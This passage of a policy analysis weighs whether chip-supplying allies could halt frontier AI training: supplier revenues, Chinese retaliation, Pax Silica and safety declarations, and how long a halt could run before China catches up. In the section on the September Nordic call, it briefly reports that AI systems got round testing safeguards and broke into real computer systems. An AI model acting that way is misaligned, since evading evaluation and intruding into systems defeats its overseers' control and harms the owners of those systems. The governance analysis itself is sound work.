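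But all these companies now earn far more from the AI boom inside the coalition than from China. South Korea accounted for 43% of ASML's sales in the second quarter and Taiwan for 30%, against 14% for China, TrendForce reports. American customers provided 64% of SK Hynix's revenue. A domestic halt would therefore threaten more of the companies' revenue than denying supply to China would.

| Company | Sales to China | Dependence on advanced chips and AI |
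|---|---|---|
| ASML | About 20% of 2026 sales | 73% of second-quarter sales went to South Korea and Taiwan |
| Tokyo Electron | Roughly a third of sales in late 2025 | Expected nearly 40% of sales from tools for advanced chips |
| SK Hynix | 25% of second-quarter 2026 revenue | 64% of revenue came from the US |
| Samsung | About ₩65 trillion of exports in 2024, across all products | Has 33% of the HBM market |
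| TSMC | About 9% of 2025 revenue | More than half of revenue came from high-performance computing |

**The Netherlands.** *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML made a profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. ASML does not expect to meet all the demand from AI in 2027 and 2028, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up with AI* (2026). While that shortage lasts, ASML could probably sell elsewhere many of the machines that China would have bought, so accepting more controls now would cost the Dutch unusually little. A domestic halt would end the shortage and make those lost sales harder to replace.

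ASML's executives disagree somewhat about what the company risks in China. Its finance chief warns that tighter controls would speed up Chinese rivals. But Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that Chinese lithography makers have made little progress and lack motivation. Both can be right if ASML's own sales keep that motivation low.

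**Japan.** Tokyo Electron is more exposed to Chinese competition than ASML because it makes deposition, etching and cleaning tools, which Chinese companies can already build. Nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased their revenue by 14% to 49% in the first half of 2026 (Hsiao 2026, *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*). Tokyo Electron may never win back customers it loses during a halt.

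Tokyo Electron, however, has come to depend less on China. China provided nearly half of its sales in early 2024. At the end of 2025, its finance director expected sales of tools for making advanced chips to offset the decline in China, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025). By November 2026, the company was forecasting a rise of almost 90% in annual operating profit, according to Chiang's *TEL sees 90% profit surge as AI chip demand stays strong* (2026).

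**South Korea.** Samsung and SK Hynix own large factories inside China, so Beijing and Washington can both pressure them. SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi makes 30% to 40% of its ordinary memory, according to a Korean news report reposted on SemiWiki (2026). The Biden administration gave both companies standing permission to equip their Chinese plants with American tools, partly to reward them for investing in the United States. The Trump administration withdrew that permission, according to Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports*, and SK Hynix's present licence covers only 2026.

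China could inspect South Korean companies' chip plants there, tax them or cut off their power. Seoul could reduce that risk only by having the companies leave, which they don't want to do. In 2022 an SK Hynix executive said the company might sell its Chinese factory in an extreme case, but the company played down the remark within hours, according to the South China Morning Post's *SK Hynix executive says Korean chip maker may sell China fab*. Chips are a larger part of SK Hynix's business than of Samsung's, so the two companies may give their government different advice.

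Taiwan's main obstacle is security rather than lost Chinese revenue, since TSMC sells little to China. Taiwan's governments have treated the chip industry as protection against invasion. President Tsai Ing-wen called it a "silicon shield" in 2021, on the theory that other countries will defend an island whose chips they cannot do without. In 2025 Taiwan rejected an American proposal to split chip production evenly between the two countries.

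A halt would make the newest AI processors less urgent for everyone, and Taiwanese leaders could reasonably worry that it would also weaken Washington's commitment to Taiwan's security. The effect is probably smaller than it sounds, because phones, cars, weapons and existing AI models would still need TSMC's chips. But no cash payment replaces a security guarantee, so the Shapley example is less accurate about what Taiwan would need in return for taking part than it is for any other member.

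### How China might retaliate

Beijing has punished each of these countries or companies in them before. In 2017, China closed most of the supermarkets that the Korean company Lotte ran there because Lotte had provided land for an American missile-defence system in South Korea. Japan lost shipments of rare earths for about two months in 2010 after it arrested a Chinese fishing captain. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users.

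Rare earths are China's most powerful tool. In April 2025, responding to US tariffs, it began to require licences for exports of seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. The rule covered exports to every country, and within two months carmakers in several countries had stopped production lines. That October China announced much broader rules, claiming authority over foreign goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The usual American threshold is 25%. China would also review sales for making advanced chips and chipmaking machines case by case, which would have directly affected ASML, TSMC and the memory makers. Beijing suspended the October rules within weeks as part of a truce with Washington.

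The Nexperia dispute shows how retaliation can put pressure on a government by hurting other countries' industries. After the Dutch order against the company in September 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that go into almost every car, and it packaged about 70% of them in China. Honda halted a factory in Mexico, and German carmakers warned that they might have to do the same. The Dutch suspended their order after seven weeks, once China had begun letting shipments through.

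Nexperia's chips have nothing to do with frontier AI, and the companies that suffered had no say in Dutch policy. A coalition that compensated only ASML and SK Hynix would therefore miss many of the likely victims. Van Gerven, quoting Politico, notes that confronting Beijing is very different for a small trading country than for the United States. If all seven jurisdictions acted on the same day, China would find it harder to single one out, though it could still choose whom to punish first.

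China's newest measure would give it less leverage over the allies, whose companies don't depend on Chinese AI as they do on Chinese magnets. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but exempts technology that is already public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models online. The controls might help a halt slightly, since a developer that moved to a third country to avoid the halt would have a harder time getting Chinese help to build a cluster.

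Chinese retaliation becomes less effective the more it is used. Japan bought about 90% of its rare earths from China in 2010 and had cut that to around 60% a decade later. But magnet supplies run out within weeks, and new mines and refineries take years to build, so coalition members would need to build up stocks before announcing a halt.

### Payments, threats and phases

Park argues that Washington must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs of export controls among its allies. For supply denial alone, this looks affordable. ASML expects a gross margin of 54% to 56% this year, so replacing its gross profit on €9 billion of sales to China would cost about €5 billion a year. By comparison, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

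No government could fully replace the earnings from the AI boom. SK Hynix alone made an operating profit of $39.7 billion in three months. Members wouldn't need to replace all the lost earnings, because some demand would remain and current prices reflect a shortage that would eventually end even without a halt. SK Hynix also has long-term agreements with around ten key customers, according to StorageNewsletter's *SK hynix* (2026), which might reduce its losses in the first year or two if the buyers honoured them. The coalition could promise to buy unsold chips, but that would add to the computing power a defector could use.

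Payments could also end after a few years. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes an industry figure who expects Chinese lithography to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. If that is right, ASML would lose part of its Chinese market with or without a halt, and members would owe it only for the years before then. State media have a motive to be optimistic about Chinese machines, so the Dutch would be unlikely to accept this forecast as the basis for their payment.

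Threats work best on free riders and suppliers that are holding out for more. US pressure worked on the Dutch in 2023, and Washington could threaten not to renew the licences for Korean-owned plants in China. But cutting off the plant at Wuxi would reduce the world's supply of memory chips and raise prices for American buyers, who would object. A government that doubts the danger might comply on paper but enforce the halt badly. One that already fears retaliation from Beijing would have to weigh it against Washington's threat, and might not side with Washington.

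The United States has also weakened its own case by letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee while asking partners for tighter controls. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by the think tank CEPA, described this as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." An ally that expects such exceptions has good reason to expect defection, and in an assurance game that expectation alone can keep it from joining.

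Phased entry suits governments that want a halt but don't trust each other. Members might begin by reporting large training runs, then cap them at their present size, and later lower the cap. At each stage, members could see whether the others were keeping their word before anyone had given up much. Phasing could also limit what suppliers can demand, if payments were made in instalments.

Phasing in export restrictions is a bad approach for the countries most exposed to China, because whoever restricts exports first faces China alone, as the Dutch did over Nexperia. It would therefore make sense to phase in the domestic halt but start every member's export restrictions on the same day. Neither measure would persuade a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated, and the most important government may think so.

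### If the United States refuses

President Trump's administration favours rapid AI development, so the US could be the holdout. The other six jurisdictions could try to stop American developers by withholding machines, processors and memory.

Taiwan and South Korea could sharply reduce the supply of new AI chips to the United States, because American designers depend on TSMC for processors and on Samsung and SK Hynix for most of their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC has a factory in Arizona, but has relied on Taiwan to package the AI chips it makes there. Micron makes most of its memory in Taiwan and Japan, so those governments could probably stop much of the remaining HBM supply. If Taiwan and South Korea acted together, most deliveries of new AI chips to American data centres would end within months.

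The six supplier jurisdictions could slow the growth of American AI for years, but they could not make a halt binding on it because they could not take back the chips already in the United States. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%. If the world total is around 40 million H100 equivalents, the American share is 30 million, ten times China's probable stock. Pooled for 100 days at 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a run of about 10^29 FLOP, five times the limit of 2×10^28 that might constrain China for several years. American developers would need less than a fifth of their country's chips to exceed that limit, and 5% to match a run on the largest existing site.

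The United States would also build replacements faster than China can, because it would start with working factories and friendly toolmakers. American companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, and Intel already uses ASML's newest EUV machines in production, according to ASML. But those machines would need Dutch parts and servicing, and Intel has little experience making large AI processors for other companies. Full replacement might take several years.

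An embargo would be enormously expensive for the six. SK Hynix earned $33.2 billion from American customers in the second quarter of 2026, or about $130 billion at an annual rate. In 2025, TSMC got roughly three-quarters of its $122 billion revenue from North America. Together, the two companies could lose more than $200 billion a year before Washington retaliated.

The United States could retaliate severely. TSMC and SK Hynix need American etching and deposition machines, spare parts and design software, and ASML needs light sources from San Diego. Washington could cut off all of these supplies, and could stop allied users from reaching American AI models, as it did briefly in June 2026. It could also reconsider stationing troops in Japan and South Korea or selling arms to Taiwan. Taiwan could do the most damage to American developers, but it also depends most on American protection, so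 few people in Washington would believe a Taiwanese threat.

Abecassis and colleagues propose that middle powers build frontier models together to reduce their dependence on American AI. That would give them more influence over Washington in the long run, but they would have to join the race first, and a halt would then have to cover their models too.

Limits on future capacity may be the easiest for members to accept. ASML plans to raise its output of EUV machines by about 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028. If the Dutch government could cap output at the 2026 level, ASML would make about 40% fewer machines in 2028 than it hopes to. The other governments could limit new memory and processor factories in the same way. Nobody would have to break an existing contract or name the United States, and suppliers might even profit from the shortage. SK Hynix had a 76% operating margin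 in a quarter when memory was scarce.

A cap would take years to reduce the number of AI chips, and it would raise prices for everyone who uses advanced chips, including the six. Washington would also understand its purpose. Still, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would be giving up growth instead of current income, and a government could lift the cap within a day if the United States agreed to negotiate.

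## Which governments have joined supply-chain and safety agreements

A halt would be easier to negotiate if the governments involved already shared a reason for it. Since December 2025, all seven jurisdictions except Taiwan have signed at least one joint statement on AI. The United States leads a series of agreements to secure the AI supply chain, and European governments have led two appeals for safer frontier models. Signing a non-binding text commits a government to little, so a signature is weak evidence of what it would give up. But the supply agreements and the safety appeals have different signatories, and that difference affects how a halt might start.

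### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington on 12 December 2025. Jacob Helberg, the department's under secretary for economic affairs, led the effort. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists seven original signatories: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reproduces the full declaration. The signatories want to reduce "coercive dependencies" and encourage joint work across the supply chain, from mineral refining to chips and "frontier foundation models". On export controls, they only recognise the importance of coordinating how they enforce their own policies to keep sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". The declaration has no common list of goods, no deadline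 and no penalty, and does not name China.

Science Business reported in January 2026 that Helberg, when pressed on what members would have to do, gave few details beyond sharing information and did not directly answer whether they would have to curtail exports to China. Julia Hess of Interface, a Berlin think tank, called the pact "a largely symbolic gesture".

The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign. (NE Global's account lists it among the signatories, but ITIF's does not.) It had still not joined in spring 2026 despite repeated American invitations, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. The EU also stayed out at first. Helberg spoke of "philosophical differences" with Brussels over software and AI, and said members must be "fundamentally aligned" with the United States on wider geopolitics, while Washington was threatening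 to take Greenland. Hess thought the US was pressing the EU to relax its AI rules to qualify. Such a condition would fit poorly with a coalition that might later have to ban large training runs.

The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature on 25 June 2026. Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the Netherlands, Germany and Greece had also joined. The Commission said it wanted stronger supply chains, better coordination among allies and new opportunities for European business, and that cooperation would also contribute to the EU's technological sovereignty. A desire for some influence over the supply chain explains the signature better than any new trust in Washington with frontier AI, since the American order against Anthropic was still keeping Fable 5 from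 European users at the time.

The dispute over export controls continued after the Netherlands joined. Five months later, the Dutch government was publicly opposing the MATCH Act, with German support. The declaration was easy for the Dutch to sign because it leaves licensing policy to each government, but for the same reason it gave the United States no new leverage over ASML.

Taiwan's status is close to an observer's. It attended the launch as a guest, and the Atlantic Council later described it as a non-signatory partner. In late June, The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) did not include it in a list of members. ITIF reports that the declaration had 25 signatories by August, but the coalition had grown mainly by adding countries such as Argentina, Greece and Kazakhstan, which control none of the chokepoints.

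### A draft letter telling partners to choose

In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

Within two months, US officials had drafted a letter warning those 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American framework and China's rival one, because "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The letter described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". Reuters obtained the draft, and *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarised it.

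Kazakhstan prompted the letter by joining both initiatives. It was the only country known to have done so, and it has large reserves of minerals that advanced chips need. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping launched the Chinese initiative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July.

The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. It therefore shows what some American officials wanted in August, and may never have become policy. They wanted a club, but countries that chose China's framework instead would have faced only a small penalty, the loss of access to shared investment opportunities. Losing access to advanced chips would have hurt them far more, and the draft is not reported to have threatened that.

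### The San Francisco declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed a more specific text at a Pax Silica retreat in San Francisco: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The State Department said the text gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

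The signatories agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technology and critical infrastructure that need protection. Sensitive technology includes goods, software, know-how, components and manufacturing capabilities that could give a hostile buyer a military or intelligence advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories also called for stronger enforcement of national rules and proposed five working groups, including one on supply-chain cooperation and one on security.

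The Netherlands, home of the only maker of EUV machines, did not sign, and neither did Taiwan, home of the main manufacturer of AI processors, or the EU. The ten signatories do include the home countries of every company that sells high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to American chip designers. By the estimates behind the participation clause, an agreement among the ten could include the two countries a short halt requires, the United States and South Korea, but it could not support a ten-year halt.

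Jiji Press's *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) interpreted the declaration as a message to China just before a US-China summit. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, interpreted it the same way. It accused the signatories of "building an exclusive small circle" and argued that their companies would lose markets if China were excluded.

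### The September call for control of frontier models

Nordic leaders made the first safety appeal in a joint statement, which the office of Finland's president published on 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The statement followed reports that AI systems had got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems.

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before they deploy a model and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

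The leaders asked states only to explore the idea of meeting when a model crosses an agreed threshold. This is the closest any of these governments has come to endorsing a trigger for a halt, since such a meeting would be a natural place to decide whether to stop. But the leaders proposed no thresholds and no rule about what the meeting could decide. Mandatory testing before deployment would restrict the release of models but not their training.

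The Finnish list of signatories had leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. When the Dutch government published the statement a day later, the count was 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*). The signatories included the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, whose government licenses ASML's machines, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, whose country hosts the makers of their mirrors and lasers. Both governments are therefore on record as wanting more control over frontier models. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

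### The Paris Call and the British plan for the G20

Some of the missing governments joined the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six signatory countries on the first day: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. By the next morning, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine, adding Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone. Among companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google did not.

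The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, rapid alerts about serious incidents, and safe channels for whistleblowers. They named loss of control among the risks, so the text is closer to the argument for a halt than one about hostile users would be. The Dutch version, unlike the Canadian one, includes "verification", which a halt would need, among the areas where the signatories want immediate results.

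Developers went further than governments on one point by committing to build fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model, "including during training and internal use", and they gave pauses as an example. A laboratory with such a mechanism could more quickly obey an order to stop. But the companies did not say what would make them use it, and no government promised to order them to.

Britain wants to go beyond declarations. In September its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming presidency of the G20. The G20 includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU, so an agreement there could reach governments that ignored the September call. However, the group normally works by consensus, which would let the United States or China block anything strict, and neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is a member. The Cabinet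 Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed three days after the Paris Call, covers AI security and international governance but also cooperation on computing power. This suggests that Britain wants both stronger rules and more AI.

### Where the seven jurisdictions stand

For the two safety appeals, which remained open to new signatories, the table uses the Finnish list of 21 September and the Dutch list of 10 November. The San Francisco column uses the State Department's list.

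| Jurisdiction | Pax Silica | San Francisco declaration | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed, December 2025 | Signed | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Signed, December 2025 | Signed | No | Signed |
| European Union | Signed, June 2026 | No | Signed by the Commission's president | No, though France, Finland and the Netherlands signed |
| Netherlands | Signed, June 2026 | No | Signed | Signed |
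| Japan | Signed, December 2025 | Signed | No | Signed |
| South Korea | Signed, December 2025 | Signed | No | No |
| Taiwan | Guest at the launch | No | No | No |

No government has signed all four of the Pax Silica Declaration, the San Francisco declaration and the two safety appeals. None of the four commits a government to halt frontier training or cap its size, though this reading of the San Francisco declaration relies on the State Department's summary.

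The four jurisdictions that have signed a safety appeal mainly control lithography, coating tools and photoresist. Most of the frontier developers, and most production of HBM and advanced processors, are in the three that have not signed: Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. If only the four signatories acted, their strongest measure would be to stop selling chipmaking machines, which would take years to reduce the supply of chips. Withholding servicing and photoresist would work faster, but it would lead to a confrontation with the other three, whose factories would be affected first.

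Taiwan and South Korea probably have different reasons for not having signed. Taiwan can seldom sign alongside governments that do not recognise it, so its absence is little evidence of what it wants. South Korea has its own law on the safety of large models and co-hosted the 2024 Seoul summit. The Paris signatories cited that summit's safety commitments as groundwork. South Korea may simply have been slow to sign, or unwilling to act before the United States.

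President Trump has rejected a slowdown, and the White House has a voluntary accord with six AI companies. A company could leave such an accord without breaking any law, and allied governments could not treat it as an American promise to them. The United States leads the supply coalition and is the government whose participation matters most to a halt, but it is also the one most openly opposed to stopping.

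### Could a halt reuse the supply agreements?

Supporters of a halt could see Pax Silica as an existing way to coordinate one. Officials from the countries that make chips now meet regularly, and the San Francisco signatories have agreed on how to identify the technologies worth protecting. This could save some of the months that allies spent on separate lists in 2023. CoCom offers a precedent, since its members kept a shared list for decades without a treaty.

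Some of the coalition's projects could also reduce leakage. The State Department has offered up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a system that would verify shipments cryptographically and compare cargo manifests with customs declarations and shipping records. It would start in Panama and might later expand. A similar system on the routes that chip smugglers use could help catch diverted processors.

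Much of this has yet to be put into practice. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had received the Panama award, or establish how much of a planned $250 million Pax Silica Fund the government had committed or spent. The San Francisco working groups were only proposals. Even if fully implemented, the agreements would cover only supply denial, because they do not let one member inspect another's data centres or question its developers.

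Sceptics' deeper objection is that a coalition formed to win a race cannot be turned to stopping it. Members joined for benefits that a halt would take away. The Atlantic Council notes that signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, and that at least three have pledged money from their sovereign wealth funds. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates bring energy and capital because they expect a boom. The State Department describes the San Francisco declaration as securing the supply chains of a coming "Super Intelligence" era. One of the proposed working groups would promote the adoption of superintelligence across the economy, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to prevent anyone from building it.

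The objection is strong, but it assumes that governments want only one thing from an agreement. Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and the EU each signed a supply agreement and a safety appeal within a year, so they evidently see no contradiction between protecting chips and controlling models. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both the San Francisco declaration and the September call. Washington's aims can also change. The Atlantic Council finds a range of views on China within the Trump administration and says Pax Silica's stance may shift.

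For now the sceptics are closer to the truth, because the United States leads the coalition and does not want to stop. Control lists and shipment checks work the same way whether members want to stay ahead of China or hold everyone to a limit, so officials could reuse them if an American government changed its mind, perhaps after a serious incident. That might save months in cutting off chip supplies. Officials would still have to build the domestic halt almost from nothing, and the Paris Call's work on evaluation, verification and shutdown mechanisms would help more with that than anything in Pax Silica.

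Any halt would need South Korea's participation because it supplies memory chips. It has signed both supply agreements but neither safety appeal. If it endorsed the Paris Call while the United States did not, that would be the first sign that an indispensable supplier was willing to differ from the United States on frontier AI.

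## Whether allies could halt while China stays outside

Even if all seven jurisdictions agreed to halt, China, their main rival, might carry on. The argument against halting without China has four steps:

1. If the allies halted, China would continue frontier development.
2. China could catch up, and then take the lead, before the halt ended.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the halt averts.
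4. So the allies should not halt without China.

The conclusion needs all three premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Would China continue?

Beijing's first response to the idea of slowing AI development suggests that China would stay outside a halt. When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment, Leicht and Singer (2026) attribute this partly to fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. A halt that also cut off China's chip supply would look even more like containment.

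Some Chinese officials may also see arms control as something that losing powers agree to. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion piece from May 2026, describes an exchange between its writer and a counterpart in Beijing. The writer reminded the counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to start cooperating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered that things had gone badly for the Soviet side. This is only one remark, but it suggests that comparisons with the Cold War may not persuade Beijing.

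Singer thinks China's position could change as its companies find evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Its leaders have already softened their tone. In November, Xi Jinping called on the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

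ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that President Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders thought the warnings were meant to help the United States. Two governments that each expect to lose by slowing down alone might still accept a joint halt. But a coalition that halted first would have no such agreement with China, so it should assume that China would continue, at least for the first year.

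### Could China catch up in time?

Chinese developers start seven to nine months behind American developers, and China has about 3 million H100 equivalents (H100e) that export controls cannot take back. Once American developers stopped, their models would no longer improve, while Chinese developers would keep working to catch up.

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect pacing to let China win the race misjudge what Beijing can do. Chinese executives have also described limits on their own companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, then a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who in 2025 called limited computing resources "the most severe problem". In 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. He also said the restrictions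 forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Both men had an interest in getting more chips, and China now makes many more of its own than it did then.

Catching up is also easier than overtaking, because distillation helps less as a developer nears the frontier. China could therefore close most of the gap at roughly its recent speed and then slow down.

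The allies might also recover a lead they had lost. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that strict enforcement of controls on chips and rented computing would give the United States 12 times China's computing power in 2027. By 2030 the ratio would be 17 if China's chip production grew slowly and 5 if it grew fast. A halt would reduce those ratios, because American companies would buy fewer chips. The smaller ratios would not affect enforcement of a fixed limit, which depends on how many chips China has. If the allies resumed training with even five times China's computing power, they could probably regain the lead within a year or two, unless their time behind had already decided the contest.

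### Would a Chinese lead be worse than the danger?

Whether the contest could be decided that quickly depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group identifies this as the central disagreement in American policy. If the first country with AI systems that can build their successors without human help gains a decisive lead, a country a few months behind might never catch up. If the effects of such systems come gradually, China's lead would be like the one the United States has now, which has been valuable but not decisive.

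Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI. Feith (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee that AI will be the driving force behind economic growth, innovation and military affairs. For someone who expects a decisive lead, these are strong reasons not to let an authoritarian government have it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the view behind them that whoever first builds human-level AI wins and everyone else loses.

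The comparison also depends on how much safer the halt would make the world if China continued. Measured by expected harm, halting alone is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of disaster > rise in the chance of a lasting Chinese lead × (harm of that lead ÷ harm of the disaster)

As an invented example, suppose the chance of disaster is 10% if everyone continues and 6% if only China does, and that a halt raises the chance of a lasting Chinese lead by 20 percentage points. The halt is worthwhile if such a lead would be less than a fifth as bad as the disaster. If the halt raised the chance of a Chinese lead by 80 points, the lead would have to be less than a twentieth as bad.

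Someone who fears human extinction could accept either ratio. The left side of the formula is the bigger problem for supporters of a halt. If the danger is that developers will lose control of their systems, a Chinese developer could lose control too. An allied halt might then change only where the disaster started, and the left side would be close to zero. Supporters can reply that China, with fewer chips, would reach dangerous capabilities later, and that everyone could use the time to prepare. The value of that time depends on the length of the delay, which also determines whether China could catch up.

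### Spending the lead

A halt that ended before China caught up would avoid the objection, because the allies would never fall behind. They would be spending their lead on safety. The longest such halt is

halt in months = (lead − reserve) ÷ catch-up speed

The lead is how many months China trails the frontier. Catch-up speed is how fast China advances during the halt relative to the frontier's pace before it, so at a speed of 1, China makes as much progress each month as the frontier used to. The reserve is the part of the lead that members want to keep, and it is zero in the table.

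| Lead | Speed 0.5 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 9 months | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 14 months | 28 months | 14 months | 7 months |
| 24 months | 48 months | 24 months | 12 months |

Epoch AI's estimates of China's lag since 2023 range from four to 14 months, and the gap is now likely seven to nine months. Anthropic hopes for a lead of up to 24 months if the United States closes the loopholes in its controls. If China gained one month on the allies for each month of a halt, today's lead would allow a halt of four to six months with three months left in reserve.

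China has trailed the United States by a fairly steady amount for years, which implies that it progressed at about the American pace (a speed of 1) while it had American models to follow. Supply denial and the lack of newer models to copy would lower that speed. Algorithmic breakthroughs, or Chinese AI systems that speed up research, could raise it. A speed of 2 is possible, but 0.5 to 1 seems more likely in the first year.

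Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers could now use the time well. When others proposed a pause in 2023, models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a sophisticated way, so researchers could learn little from studying them. To get a year from a seven- to nine-month lead, the allies would have to hold China to a speed of 0.58 to 0.75. Two years would require a speed of 0.29 to 0.38, which looks unachievable without much tighter supply denial or China's agreement.

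Slowing down would use up the allies' lead more gradually than stopping, because the gap would close at China's speed minus their own. If China moved at the allies' original speed and the allies slowed to half that, a seven-month lead would last 14 months. By then the allies would be seven months behind their original schedule, the same delay as from a seven-month halt.

Slowing down works better if China is slower too. If China moved at a speed of 0.6, the allies could halt fully for almost 12 months before losing their lead. If they slowed to 0.3 instead, they could keep that up for 23 months and end up 16 months behind schedule. At 0.6, they would never lose the lead. However, their models would keep getting more capable during the slowdown, which a halt is meant to prevent.

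### Amodei: democracies first, with controls in place

Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. They check its training processes as well as finished models, and report incidents. Bank regulators sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Anthropic has committed to this on its own and has begun working with such evaluators.
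2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some kinds of coordination raise legal problems.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The third step in the later essay is to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he believes developers can build AI safely, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

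China has to do little under this plan at first. The allies have to promise one another that their developers will slow down, and the evaluators make it possible to check that they do. Leicht doubts that Washington will help, since Trump has shown no interest in pacing and might even use antitrust law against companies that coordinate. Chip controls are essential to the plan because they slow China while the allies slow themselves. Rhodium Group likewise argues that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can't risk adopting them unless China slows down in parallel.

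But controls give China no reason to sign anything if they stay in place whatever it does. Under this plan, the allies can offer China safety information and limits on their own developers, but not chips or an equal position. Those offers might be enough to get an agreement on accidents, which both sides want to avoid. They are much less likely to get a limit on training, because China would be agreeing to stay behind.

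### Goldstein and Salib: throttling as a bargaining threat

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to win a mutual one. Denying China chips is the obvious way to throttle its AI, and under this proposal the United States would give up that option in exchange for mutual pacing.

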